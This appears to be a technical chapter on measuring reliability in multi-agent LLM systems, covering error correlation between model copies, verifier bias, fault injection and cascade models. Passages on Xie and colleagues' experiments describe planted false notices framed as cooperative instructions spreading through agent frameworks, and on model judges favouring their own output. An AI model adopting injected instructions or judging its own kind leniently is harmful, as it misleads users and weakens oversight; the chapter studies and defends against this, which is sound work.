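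Estimates of $r$ are unstable when failures are rare. With 100 items and a 5% error rate, one extra joint failure raises the estimate by about 0.21. The margin of error should come from resampling whole items, and estimating $r$ for a reliable system requires many more items, or harder ones.

Sub-agents often work on different parts of a job instead of the same item. The evaluator should then check, across many jobs, whether a failure in one part makes a failure in another more likely. This correlation can differ a lot from the correlation on identical items.

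### How many agents a group is worth

The error correlation can be turned into a more intuitive number. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive it with a correction from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers. Let every agent be right with probability $p$, and let every pair have error correlation $r$. The share of agents that are right on an item then has variance

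$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)r\bigr).$$

For a group of independent agents of size $N_{\text{eff}}$, the variance would be $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

As the group grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. At $r = 0.5$, five agents count as about 1.7 and a hundred count as about 2. To get more than two agents' worth of evidence from such a group, builders have to lower the correlation.

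The effective number describes how precise an average is. What correlation does to a job depends on how the job uses the agents, and a simple model shows this. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, assume that with probability $r$ all the agents share one outcome, and otherwise they succeed or fail independently. This gives every pair a correlation of exactly $r$. For five agents that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives these success rates:

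| What the job needs | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent right, and a way to recognise it | 99.97% | 90% | 80% |
| A majority right | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| All five right | 33% | 56% | 80% |

Correlation between failures lowers reliability when the copies back each other up and raises it when every part has to succeed. The same system can contain both arrangements, for instance when sub-agents research different parts and a group of copies then votes on the conclusion. An evaluator who knows $r$ therefore still needs to know which row of the table applies.

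### Thirty copies of a small model

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 agents. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 724 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,017 maths problems with numeric answers from GSM-Hard. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it received the other copies' answers before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it received its own previous response, formatted as if a colleague had written it. In a placebo condition, it received answers to unrelated questions.

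The headline result is that thirty debating copies produced no more variety of answers on the MMLU questions than a single copy. Variety is not the same as independent error, though. The study estimates correlation as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{N A - 1}{N-1},$$

where $A$ is the probability that two agents drawn at random give the same answer. If the draw can pick the same agent twice, this is simply the share of pairs that agree. Right answers therefore push it up. Thirty agents that are each right 90% of the time and fail independently would agree at least 81% of the time, and the formula would count them as 1.2 agents at most.

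An appendix also reports the correlation of errors, so the two can be compared. These are the values for groups of 30:

| Task and condition | Agreement | Error correlation | Effective number, from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, debate | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| GPQA, debate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GSM-Hard, debate | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GSM-Hard, self-correction | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| GSM-Hard, placebo | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

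Agreement approximates shared error fairly well on multiple-choice questions, because agents that are wrong have only three wrong options to choose from. It is a poor approximation on the maths problems, because two copies that both fail can still disagree by reaching different wrong numbers. The thirty self-correcting copies count as about 2.3 agents by agreement, 1.4 by error correlation, and 6.1 by a third measure in the study, which is based on how widely the answers spread.

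Whether the wrong answers differ still matters for voting. If ten copies give the right number and the other twenty each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins easily, even though most copies failed. Evaluators of voting systems should therefore record whether two copies that fail on an item give the same wrong answer.

The copies' errors were already highly correlated before any discussion, at 0.96 on MMLU and 0.92 on GPQA. This is consistent with Bertalanič and Fortuna's remark that independent sampling has zero correlation by construction, because that remark holds only within a single question, as with System B. The set-up probably explains part of the correlation. The temperature was fairly low, at 0.4, and the prompt required the copies to answer before reasoning, which left little room for their answers to differ. Copies that reason first might make less correlated errors.

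Debate did not make voting more accurate than self-correction did either. With 30 copies, accuracy after the two methods differed by at most two percentage points on all three tasks. On GSM-Hard, revision raised accuracy from 10% to 26–28% whether or not the copies saw each other's work. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent as self-correction.

Unanimity was a poor sign of correctness on hard questions. After debate, all thirty copies gave the same answer on 76% of the GPQA questions. They agreed on a wrong answer on 48% of all GPQA questions, so a user who trusted unanimous answers would have been misled more often than not.

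Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted a formula to groups of two, three and five copies and used it to predict the effective number for groups of 7 to 30. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions were off by 5.5% on average, so a small pilot is worthwhile. But all the agents had the same role and none had tools, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a system whose sub-agents search different sources.

### What a second reading adds

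Copies can also share a source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) separates errors in the source from errors in reading it. (A Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many.) The experiment gave one small language model invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue. Each memo contained three figures, two of them stated indirectly, and the model had to combine them into a total. The total implied by these figures differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, as it might in a real source.

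In 300 invented cases, up to 32 separate calls read the same memo. Bara then combined the reports as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval for the true revenue. The interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because it kept shrinking as reports were added while the estimate hardly improved.

Allowing for the shared memo corrected most of this, but coverage still dropped as low as 85% because the calls tended to misread the memo in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between their reading errors at 0.72, using 100 separate cases. With this correlation included, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports.

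These values imply that any number of reports from the copies is worth at most about 1.2 independent reports. If the copies had shared only the memo and made independent reading errors, the limit would have been about 3. The raw data support the lower limit, since going from 1 report to 32 reduced the variance of the average by only 18%.

Bara decided to test for correlated reading errors only after the simpler model had failed, and describes that part of the work as exploratory. It also used only one small model, whose arithmetic was unreliable. The 0.72 figure is best taken as an example of how large the effect can be.

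Adding sources helped far more than adding model calls. When 16 calls each read a different memo about the same company, the simple method's interval contained the truth 92.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% when all 16 read the same memo. The same model read every memo, so its mistakes can't have been strongly correlated from one memo to the next. This is encouraging for systems whose sub-agents read different documents, at least when the documents are as simple as these.

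An orchestrator can't reliably tell from the reports alone whether they are independent. Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer. That answer is about 84% likely to be right if the reports are independent but only 70% likely if one is a copy of the other, and the orchestrator sees the same two reports in either case.

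Bara also tested a method that groups reports by similarity of wording and counts each group once. Rewording the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04, which was within the noise. The scaffolding should therefore record which sources each sub-agent used, so that the orchestrator does not count five summaries of one press release as five confirmations.

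### Separately built programs and different models

Using different models to get different errors is similar to an approach software engineers tried decades ago, in which separate programmers wrote the same program and the versions' outputs were put to a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and each version was run on a million test inputs. Most of the versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed.

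Different people wrote these programs independently, but the programs still failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for many people. Copies of a language model share those difficulties and also share everything the model learned in training.

Different language models also fail together. In the thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models to decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out, such as whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

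Each of the three models answered 81% to 82% of the questions correctly. If they had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.9% of the time, half a percentage point better than the best single model. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.4%. At an average correlation of 0.60, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent models.

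The shared-cause model would have predicted about 86%, which was too high here. Pairwise correlation measures how often two models fail together but not how often the third fails with them. All three were wrong on 114 questions, slightly fewer than the shared-cause model predicts. On another 89 questions, two wrong models outvoted a right one, more than twice the predicted number. An evaluator who wants to know how well a vote works should therefore count the votes directly and use $r$ to explain the result.

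All three models received the same search results, which must have raised the correlation. In one case, none of the ten sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, and all three models wrongly concluded that he hadn't. A new search might have corrected this, but another model with the same ten sources probably couldn't have. In another case, the models had the evidence and misjudged it in the same way. Asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, all three found figures adding up to about $825 billion but answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

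The study has no condition with three copies of one model, so it can't show how much the mixing helped. Bertalanič and Fortuna made that comparison, measuring agreement instead of error, and found that mixing helped only a little. In mixed groups of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, agents from the same family agreed at a rate of 0.82 and agents from different families at 0.76. Measured by variety of answers, thirty mixed agents on the MMLU questions counted as 1.34 agents, compared with 1.12 for thirty copies of Qwen.

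In the same experiments, larger and stronger models agreed more. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 87% alone, and five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 agents. Agreement tends to rise with accuracy, so these results don't show that copies of better models share more of their errors. Showing that would require measuring the correlation between the copies' errors.

Kota also let the three models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Kota attributes the drop to confident wrong arguments persuading models that had been right, but the thesis's own counts don't support this. Revisions turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of two. The counts also imply that each model was already five to seven points less accurate in the first round, before seeing the others' reasoning, than when tested alone. A difference in the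 prompts or between the runs seems a more likely cause.

Disagreement was more useful than the vote. The three models were right 88.3% of the time when they agreed, but their majority answer was right only 57.8% of the time when they split. They agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and were right on 97.9% of those. A system could answer those questions itself and send the rest to a person. Copies of a single model probably would not give an equally good signal, given how often the thirty copies of Qwen were unanimous and wrong.

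### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Some builders claim that voting can make unreliable agents almost perfect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes Lyzr's system, which divides a job into small actions, has several agents do each one, and takes a vote. It starts with five agents and adds more when the vote is close, up to 13. The paper reports that with agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the system makes 3.4 errors per million actions, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing.

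The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Patel and colleagues recognise that they may not, and give a bound for the error of the vote when the correlation is $\rho$:

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p.$$

Here $p$ is the error rate of one agent and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of a vote among independent agents. This is the shared-cause model again. They conclude from it that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard.

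That can't be right. At a correlation of 0.99 the agents are almost one agent, and the vote would be wrong nearly 5% of the time. Setting the bound equal to the target $T$ of 3.4 per million and solving for the correlation gives

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{T - P_{\text{ind}}}{p - P_{\text{ind}}}.$$

The published formula has $p - T$ in the numerator instead, so it gives one minus the correct value. This is the share of cases in which the agents must be independent, but Patel and colleagues read it as the tolerable correlation.

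With 13 agents, $P_{\text{ind}}$ is about 1.03 per million, and the highest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. The 0.99 figure refers to 11 agents, which would miss the target even if they were independent, because they would still be wrong 5.8 times per million.

Patel and colleagues report much higher correlations for their own agents: 0.42 for one model, 0.18 for one model with varied temperatures, and about 0.08 for models from different families. At 0.08, their bound is about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. At 0.42, it is about 21,000, twice the 10,000 they give for a single GPT-4o agent. Kota's results suggest that even these bounds may be optimistic, since Kota found correlations far above 0.08 and the vote did worse than the shared-cause model predicts.

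The 3.4 was also calculated rather than counted from observed errors. According to an appendix, the error figures come from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. (For 13 agents, the formula actually gives 1.0 per million.) An evaluator would have to check about a million actions to observe three or four errors at the 3.4 rate. Voting may still have improved the system, but the published figures can't show by how much.

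### A copy that checks a copy

The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that runs on the same base model as the agents it checks. Suppose the verifier solves each item itself and rejects the agent's answer if the two differ. If agent and verifier each fail on 20% of items with $r = 0.5$, the verifier is also wrong on 60% of the items the agent gets wrong, so it is guaranteed to catch only 40% of the agent's errors. An independent verifier with the same failure rate would catch at least 80%. Either verifier also catches an error when both answers are wrong but different.

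A verifier that reads finished work instead of redoing it may also be biased towards it. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other writers' at better than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, self-preference rose too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own. Removing the author's name is therefore not enough to prevent the bias. The models in the 2024 study are now old, so an evaluator should measure the size of the effect again.

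To distinguish self-preference from a blind spot, the evaluator can insert the same known errors into work by the base model and work by another model, add an equal number of correct pieces from each, and give everything to the verifier. The correct pieces are needed because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every error. If the verifier accepts the base model's work more often, whether right or wrong, it is showing self-preference. If it misses the same kinds of error regardless of which model wrote the text, it has a blind spot. Running a verifier from another model family on the same material shows whether switching would help.

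Giving the verifier a fresh context is easy and usually sensible, because the verifier then sees the task and the result but not the reasoning that led the first agent astray. Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment offers some indirect support. On GPQA, copies that saw their own earlier response were unanimously wrong on 35% of questions, compared with 11% for copies that saw unrelated material. Both groups had their previous answer in the prompt, so the earlier reasoning seems to have helped the error persist. But unanimous right answers were also rarer among the copies that saw unrelated material, so some of the difference may just be noise.

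Copies run in fresh contexts still share the same weights, so their errors can still be correlated. Every reading in Bara's experiment was a separate call, and the errors had a correlation of 0.72.

An executable check is a program that tests the work, so it doesn't share the model's tendency to make particular errors. It suits anything that a computer can calculate or look up. In Bara's memos, the model often got the arithmetic wrong, and a few lines of code could have added up the figures correctly once the model had extracted them. For code, the check is a test suite. But if the same model writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task and let a faulty program pass. A person should write the most important tests, or at least check them against the original request.

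When no program can judge the work, a verifier from another model family is worth trying if it is good enough at the task. Given Kota's correlations, it will probably miss many of the same errors. It helps most with mistakes that come from one model's habits. When the evidence is missing or misleading, it helps least and needs permission to search for new sources.

When the grader shares a system's base model, the failures it misses inflate the reported score. This also biases comparisons, because the grader marks that system more leniently than its competitors. The check against human verdicts from the previous section can reveal this bias if the evaluator calculates the share of missed failures separately for each system's base model.

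## Measuring how an error spreads between agents

The correlation tests kept the copies apart, so no copy could pick up another's errors. In a real run, the copies read each other's work, and one copy's mistake can spread to others that would have got the same point right alone. To measure this, an evaluator plants a known fault in a run and tracks how it spreads. Engineers have long used this method, called fault injection, to test computers and networks, because many faults are too rare to wait for.

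### Planting a fault

The evaluator first chooses a fault. These five cover much of what can go wrong between an orchestrator and its sub-agents:

| Fault | How to plant it | What a reliable system does |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Change one claim in a sub-agent's report | Notices a conflict with other evidence, or checks the claim |
| Ambiguous brief | Delete the period or region from a brief | Asks, or states which reading it chose |
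| Lost message | Drop a report, or deliver only half of it | Requests it again, or marks the gap |
| Failed tool | Make a search return an error or an outdated page | Tries another tool, or reports the failure |
| Stalled agent | Hold back a sub-agent's reply | Stops waiting and reassigns the part |

The experimenter next chooses where and when to introduce the fault. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturb messages when an agent requests an action, when the result comes back, and when an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. They leave the first message of the job alone, because losing it can stop the run from starting. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, also vary how many agents receive the fault. They give the same misinformation either to every agent that reads the shared input or to a single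 agent. Only the single-agent version isolates spreading, because agents that all read the same false input can go wrong without any contact with each other.

Every faulty run needs a matching clean run with the same task, model, prompts and tools. Zhou and colleagues send the clean runs through the same interception software, which passes the message on unchanged, so the software can't explain a difference. But two clean runs also differ by chance, so comparing one pair proves little. A practical solution is to save a clean run just before the point where the fault is introduced and continue it many times from there, adding the fault in half of the continuations. The clean run doesn't have to succeed, and Yu and colleagues accept one that gets the task wrong because they want to know what the fault changed.

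Some planted faults never reach an agent, for instance because the run ends before the message that the evaluator meant to corrupt is sent. Zhou and colleagues compare the message sent with the message delivered and count only the faults that arrived, 15,882 in their main experiment. Including the others would overstate how many faults the system withstood.

### Following it through the trace

A timeout is easy to follow through a multi-agent system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected delay, timeout or missing tool on the trace step where it occurred, so the evaluator can read the trace from that step onward.

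A false claim is harder to trace because agents paraphrase. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a usable test in *From Spark to Fire*. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count.

A person or a model has to apply this test, and a model can get it wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026), which tests tool-using agents with twelve kinds of tool fault, reports that the fault propagated in 52% of runs on average. It presents this figure as an upper bound because the model that judged the runs may have wrongly labeled some as showing propagation.

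Four measures summarise the result:

- The propagation rate is the share of delivered faults that at least one other agent adopts.
- The detection rate is the share of delivered faults that an agent or a check flags before the final answer.
- The recovery rate is the share of detected faults that the system then repairs.
- The change in final success is the success rate of the faulty runs minus that of the clean runs.

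Suppose an evaluator changes the opening date of a chip factory in one sub-agent's report and continues the run 100 times. The orchestrator relies on the false date in 55 runs (a propagation rate of 55%), leaves it out in 5 and flags it in 40 (a detection rate of 40%). In 30 of the 40 flagged runs it finds the right date (a recovery rate of 75%), and in the other 10 it leaves a gap where the date should be. If 80% of runs without the false date succeed, and so do 80% of the 35 runs in which the orchestrator leaves it out or corrects it, while the other 65 fail, final success drops from 80% to 28%.

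The clean runs also give the false alarm rate, which is how often the orchestrator flags a report with no planted fault.

Measuring only final success would miss much of how an error spreads. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 89.4% of the delivered faults had a recorded effect on later work, and 80.2% ended in failure. But 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had affected them. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% for failures involving messages that arrived with part of their content missing. A report missing a paragraph can still look normal, so the agent that receives it has little reason to ask for the rest.

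### What the orchestrator's check is worth

A measured detection rate shows how much protection the orchestrator gives. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a formula for $n$ sub-agents that work on separate parts of a job. Each makes an error with probability $p$, and the orchestrator catches a share $d$ of the errors. The probability that at least one error reaches the answer is

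$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

If six sub-agents each err 5% of the time and nothing checks their work, at least one error reaches the answer in 26% of runs. This drops to 11% if the orchestrator catches 60% of errors, but only to 22% if it catches 20%. The orchestrator would have to catch about 83% of errors to bring the figure down to 5%.

In this formula, an error counts as caught only if it is removed, so the catch rate is the detection rate multiplied by the recovery rate. If the orchestrator flags 60% of errors but repairs only half of those, it catches 30%, and an error still reaches the answer in 19% of runs.

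The formula also assumes that the sub-agents err independently and that the orchestrator has the same, independent chance of catching each error. Copies of one model may not meet either assumption. If all six always err in the same runs, only 5% of runs contain an error, but the orchestrator has to catch all six errors at once. With a 60% chance of catching each, it would do so in about 5% of those runs, so the check would only reduce the share of bad answers from 5.0% to 4.8%. A real orchestrator might do better by checking the other reports more closely after finding one error. But it might also share the sub-agents' blind spots, and the measured catch rate would then be too high for the errors those blind spots cause.

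Kim and colleagues report 17.2-fold error amplification for independent workers and 4.4-fold for a central orchestrator. These figures agree with the direction of this calculation, though Banu warns against treating them as values for the formula.

### Where the fault enters

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, describes an early experiment. They made agents faulty by rewriting their role descriptions or inserting errors into their messages, and compared several ways of arranging the agents. Performance fell least in a hierarchy with one agent above others that could talk to each other.

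Later experiments show that this depends on the type of fault. Zhou and colleagues compared Flat, Sequential and Hierarchical arrangements on 100 tasks with three model configurations. Under communication faults, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs, Sequential in 3.3% and Hierarchical in 3.2%.

Nearly all of Flat's advantage came from faults in the last handoff, where an agent passes its evidence to the one that checks or decides. When that message was lost, Flat's success rate was about 66 points higher than the other two arrangements'. In Flat, the evidence could often reach the deciding agent by another path. When the fault affected an action request or a returning result, the three arrangements differed by less than 0.7 points. In a hierarchy, the agent above can compare several agents' answers, which can help when one of them is wrong but not when the evidence never reaches it.

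On the same faulty tasks, switching to the Flat arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while switching the base model fixed only between 0.2% and 4.5%.

Xie and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which false information is passed on intact. In each of six popular agent frameworks, they added a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved to the first agent's instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% had in the sixth, LangChain. The teams included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

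Agents tend to trust their own instructions, so this experiment measures how well a mistake spreads once the first agent believes it, but not how often an agent would come to believe it.

How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent it started in. In CrewAI and LangGraph, both arranged as a star, an error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the system, while one planted in a worker infected 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A test that corrupts only the workers' reports would make such a system look safe, so the evaluator should also plant faults in the central agent's plan and briefs.

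Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to correct the longer it stays in the system, but their measurements support this only weakly. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, they counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of polluted work. This measure counts the polluted work produced before the intervention, so it grows with delay even if a late correction works as well as an early one. A better test would be to introduce the same correction at different times and record how often the final answer is correct.

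### A model of cascades

Banu's formula covers one step, from the sub-agents to the orchestrator. If the agents exchange messages over several rounds, an error can also return to agents that had dropped it. Xie and colleagues describe this with a model like those for epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds a particular false claim at round $t$. The spreading rate $\beta$ is the probability that a message from an agent holding the claim makes its reader adopt it. The correction rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. Then

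$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product runs over the agents whose messages $i$ reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. In the second, the square bracket is the probability that at least one incoming message persuades an agent that doesn't hold it. The model treats the messages as independent attempts.

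While the claim is still rare, the products of small probabilities hardly matter, and the equation becomes approximately linear:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr]\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of the communication network, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, the claim spreads when

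$$\beta\lambda > \delta.$$

The eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies. In a fully connected group of five, every agent sends to four others, so the routes multiply by 4 each round and $\lambda = 4$. In a star of five, the central agent sends to four workers, but each worker sends only to the central agent. The routes multiply by 4 every two rounds, or by 2 per round on average, so $\lambda = 2$.

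Suppose that the star and the fully connected group use identical agents, that one message in ten persuades its reader, and that agents drop the claim 30% of the time. In the star, $\beta\lambda$ is 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the number of agents holding the claim falls by about 10% a round. In the fully connected group, $\beta\lambda$ is 0.4, so the number grows by about 10% a round.

### What the fitted values mean

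To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials per arrangement. These are the results for three of the four arrangements, with the eigenvalues added:

| Arrangement | Spreading rate $\beta$ | Correction rate $\delta$ | Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
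| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents have nothing to correct. The near-zero correction rates are therefore weak evidence about real errors. The spreading rates measure how readily agents repeat text, which they may do far more often than they would accept a mistake. The fit was close, but Xie and colleagues fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters to four averaged points, so a close fit was likely.

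They also fitted the model to runs from their attack experiments, where the planted text was a harmful instruction. The spreading rate was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI, although both use a star-shaped network. The rate depends on how a framework words and routes its messages, so an evaluator can't infer it from the shape of the network alone.

The linear approximation fails quickly in small groups because it is accurate only when the claim is rare, and a single agent is already 20% of a group of five. With the fitted values for the fully connected group, the linear formula predicts that 121% of the agents will hold the claim after two rounds, while the full equation predicts 78%.

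The condition fails more clearly for the one-way chain. The chain's eigenvalue is 0, so the condition predicts that the codeword will not spread, but it reached 92% of the agents. A claim crosses each link once and never comes back, but one pass is enough to reach every agent. The eigenvalue doesn't capture this because it describes growth over many rounds, and a job ends after a few.

The condition can also overpredict spread. After Xie and colleagues added the defence described below, $\beta\lambda$ was still larger than $\delta$ in all four defended cases they checked. This should have meant continued growth, but final coverage was only 4% to 18%. They describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

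Yu and colleagues measure how much each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then add up the effects along every path in the workflow. This method doesn't use the threshold, and it works for both chains and groups with feedback, provided the number of rounds is finite. In tests on six workflows with three Qwen base models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the result directly.

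Susceptibility here means how much the final text changes, relative to the size of the planted error. An evaluator can use it to find which of several designs lets errors through most easily, but not to estimate the probability of failure. Yu and colleagues also used their estimates to decide which agent should receive extra retrieved evidence. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by 19 points on average, with 16% more tokens. Some of that gain might have come from the added evidence, regardless of which agent received it.

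### Blocking false claims between agents

The defence that Xie and colleagues tested inspects every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence holds the message back and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The remaining claims are uncertain, and the defence handles them in one of three modes. Speed mode passes them on with a warning, Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and Strict mode verifies them all.

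The tests covered three frameworks and three ways of wording a planted false claim. The comparison is with agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them:

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable and free of it | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

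Results in some settings were weaker than the averages suggest. With LangGraph, Speed kept the false claim out of only 58.3% of results when the claim was framed as a cooperative instruction. Verification also relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves, and a system working on open questions would often have no source as good to check against.

Detecting errors barely helped when the system didn't also block them. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that holds messages back, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version also used more tokens than the other reduced versions. An evaluator who finds a high detection rate should check in the trace that the warning changed what the next agent received.

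Two existing defences kept the false claim out of 79% and 76% of results, but they often did so by stopping the work, so only 11% and 16% of their results were both usable and free of the claim.

### Recovering from failed tools

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) studies recovery from failures. Its orchestrator manages a single tool-using agent without sub-agents, but the same kinds of repair also apply to multi-agent systems. The orchestrator monitors for signs of failure, infers a cause and picks a matching repair. It retries after a timeout, searches again if a document is out of date, and consults another source if two disagree. A budget limits the number of attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

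The main experiment is a simulation without a live language model. It uses 100 invented tasks and tools that behave predictably, and it plants faults at up to half of the tool steps. Over 1,800 runs per method, the self-healing orchestrator succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying, 93.8% for replanning the whole job and 70.1% for a fixed workflow with no recovery.

Choosing the right repair mattered most when few attempts were allowed. With one recovery attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0% of runs, replanning in 88.2% and retrying in 85.3%. With five attempts, all three succeeded in more than 99% of runs.

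Suresh Babu and Agrawal define the recovery rate as the share of detected failures that the system repairs. By that definition, a version that succeeded in every run should have a rate of 100%, but their tables give 33.0%. The published rates make sense if they are shares of all runs, including those without a fault. On that reading, self-healing recovered about 96% of the runs that needed recovery, and retrying recovered about 81%.

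A separate simulation included wrong but plausible tool results that raised no error message. Without a verifier, between 13.2% and 17.6% of outputs were wrong and undetected, compared with none when a verifier was used. But this verifier had access to the tasks' own success criteria, so the result shows that the system can act on a correct warning, not how often a real verifier would give one.

There were far fewer runs with a live model, and they didn't reproduce the advantage. The model chose the tools, wrote their inputs and composed the answers, while the tools and faults stayed artificial. The tasks were too easy to separate the three recovery methods, which all succeeded in 30 out of 30 runs. In a further test, switching off the verifier led to one fewer success in 30, although the detection rate dropped from 46.7% to 20.0%.

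In the simulation, removing the verifier made no difference to success when the faults were obvious, such as timeouts or malformed output. But a sub-agent can also send the orchestrator a fluent report with a wrong date, which gives no such sign of a fault. A system that passes every test with failed tools may therefore still have no defense against this kind of error.

### Planted errors and natural ones

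All of these rates depend strongly on what the evaluator plants. In Xie and colleagues' attack experiments, a false claim inserted as a plain statement in a message seldom reached the final result in most settings. When the claim was framed as a cooperative instruction, such as company policy, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A detection rate measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another. A sub-agent that makes a mistake without being attacked will usually state it confidently and in the expected format.

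*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes two ways to make realistic faults. One is to take a correct output from a clean run and alter it according to a catalogue of 14 known failure modes. The other is to have a model label the failures in past runs and then replay those failures.

Altering a correct output lets the evaluator isolate the effect of an error, because everything else stays the same. But the edit often leaves clues. If a report contains a total and the three figures behind it, and the evaluator changes only the total, the figures no longer add up to it. A sub-agent that had misread the source would probably have written a report consistent with its mistake.

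Copies of one model may also find the kinds of mistakes they make more plausible than other mistakes. This is inferred from evidence that copies misread the same source in the same way and that models favour work resembling their own. If so, an orchestrator will reject a planted error more often than a natural one from a sub-agent with the same weights, so errors taken from real failed runs make a stricter test.

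To run this test, the evaluator takes the first wrong message from a failed run and inserts it into a clean run of the same task, at the same point and in answer to an equivalent brief. That message is hard to find when nobody planted the fault. In separate continuations of the same clean run, the evaluator inserts an edited error of similar importance and an error made by a different model. If the orchestrator catches 60% of the edited errors but only 20% of the errors taken from failed runs, the six-agent system from the earlier example lets an error through in 22% of runs, while a test with edited errors alone would give a figure of 11%.

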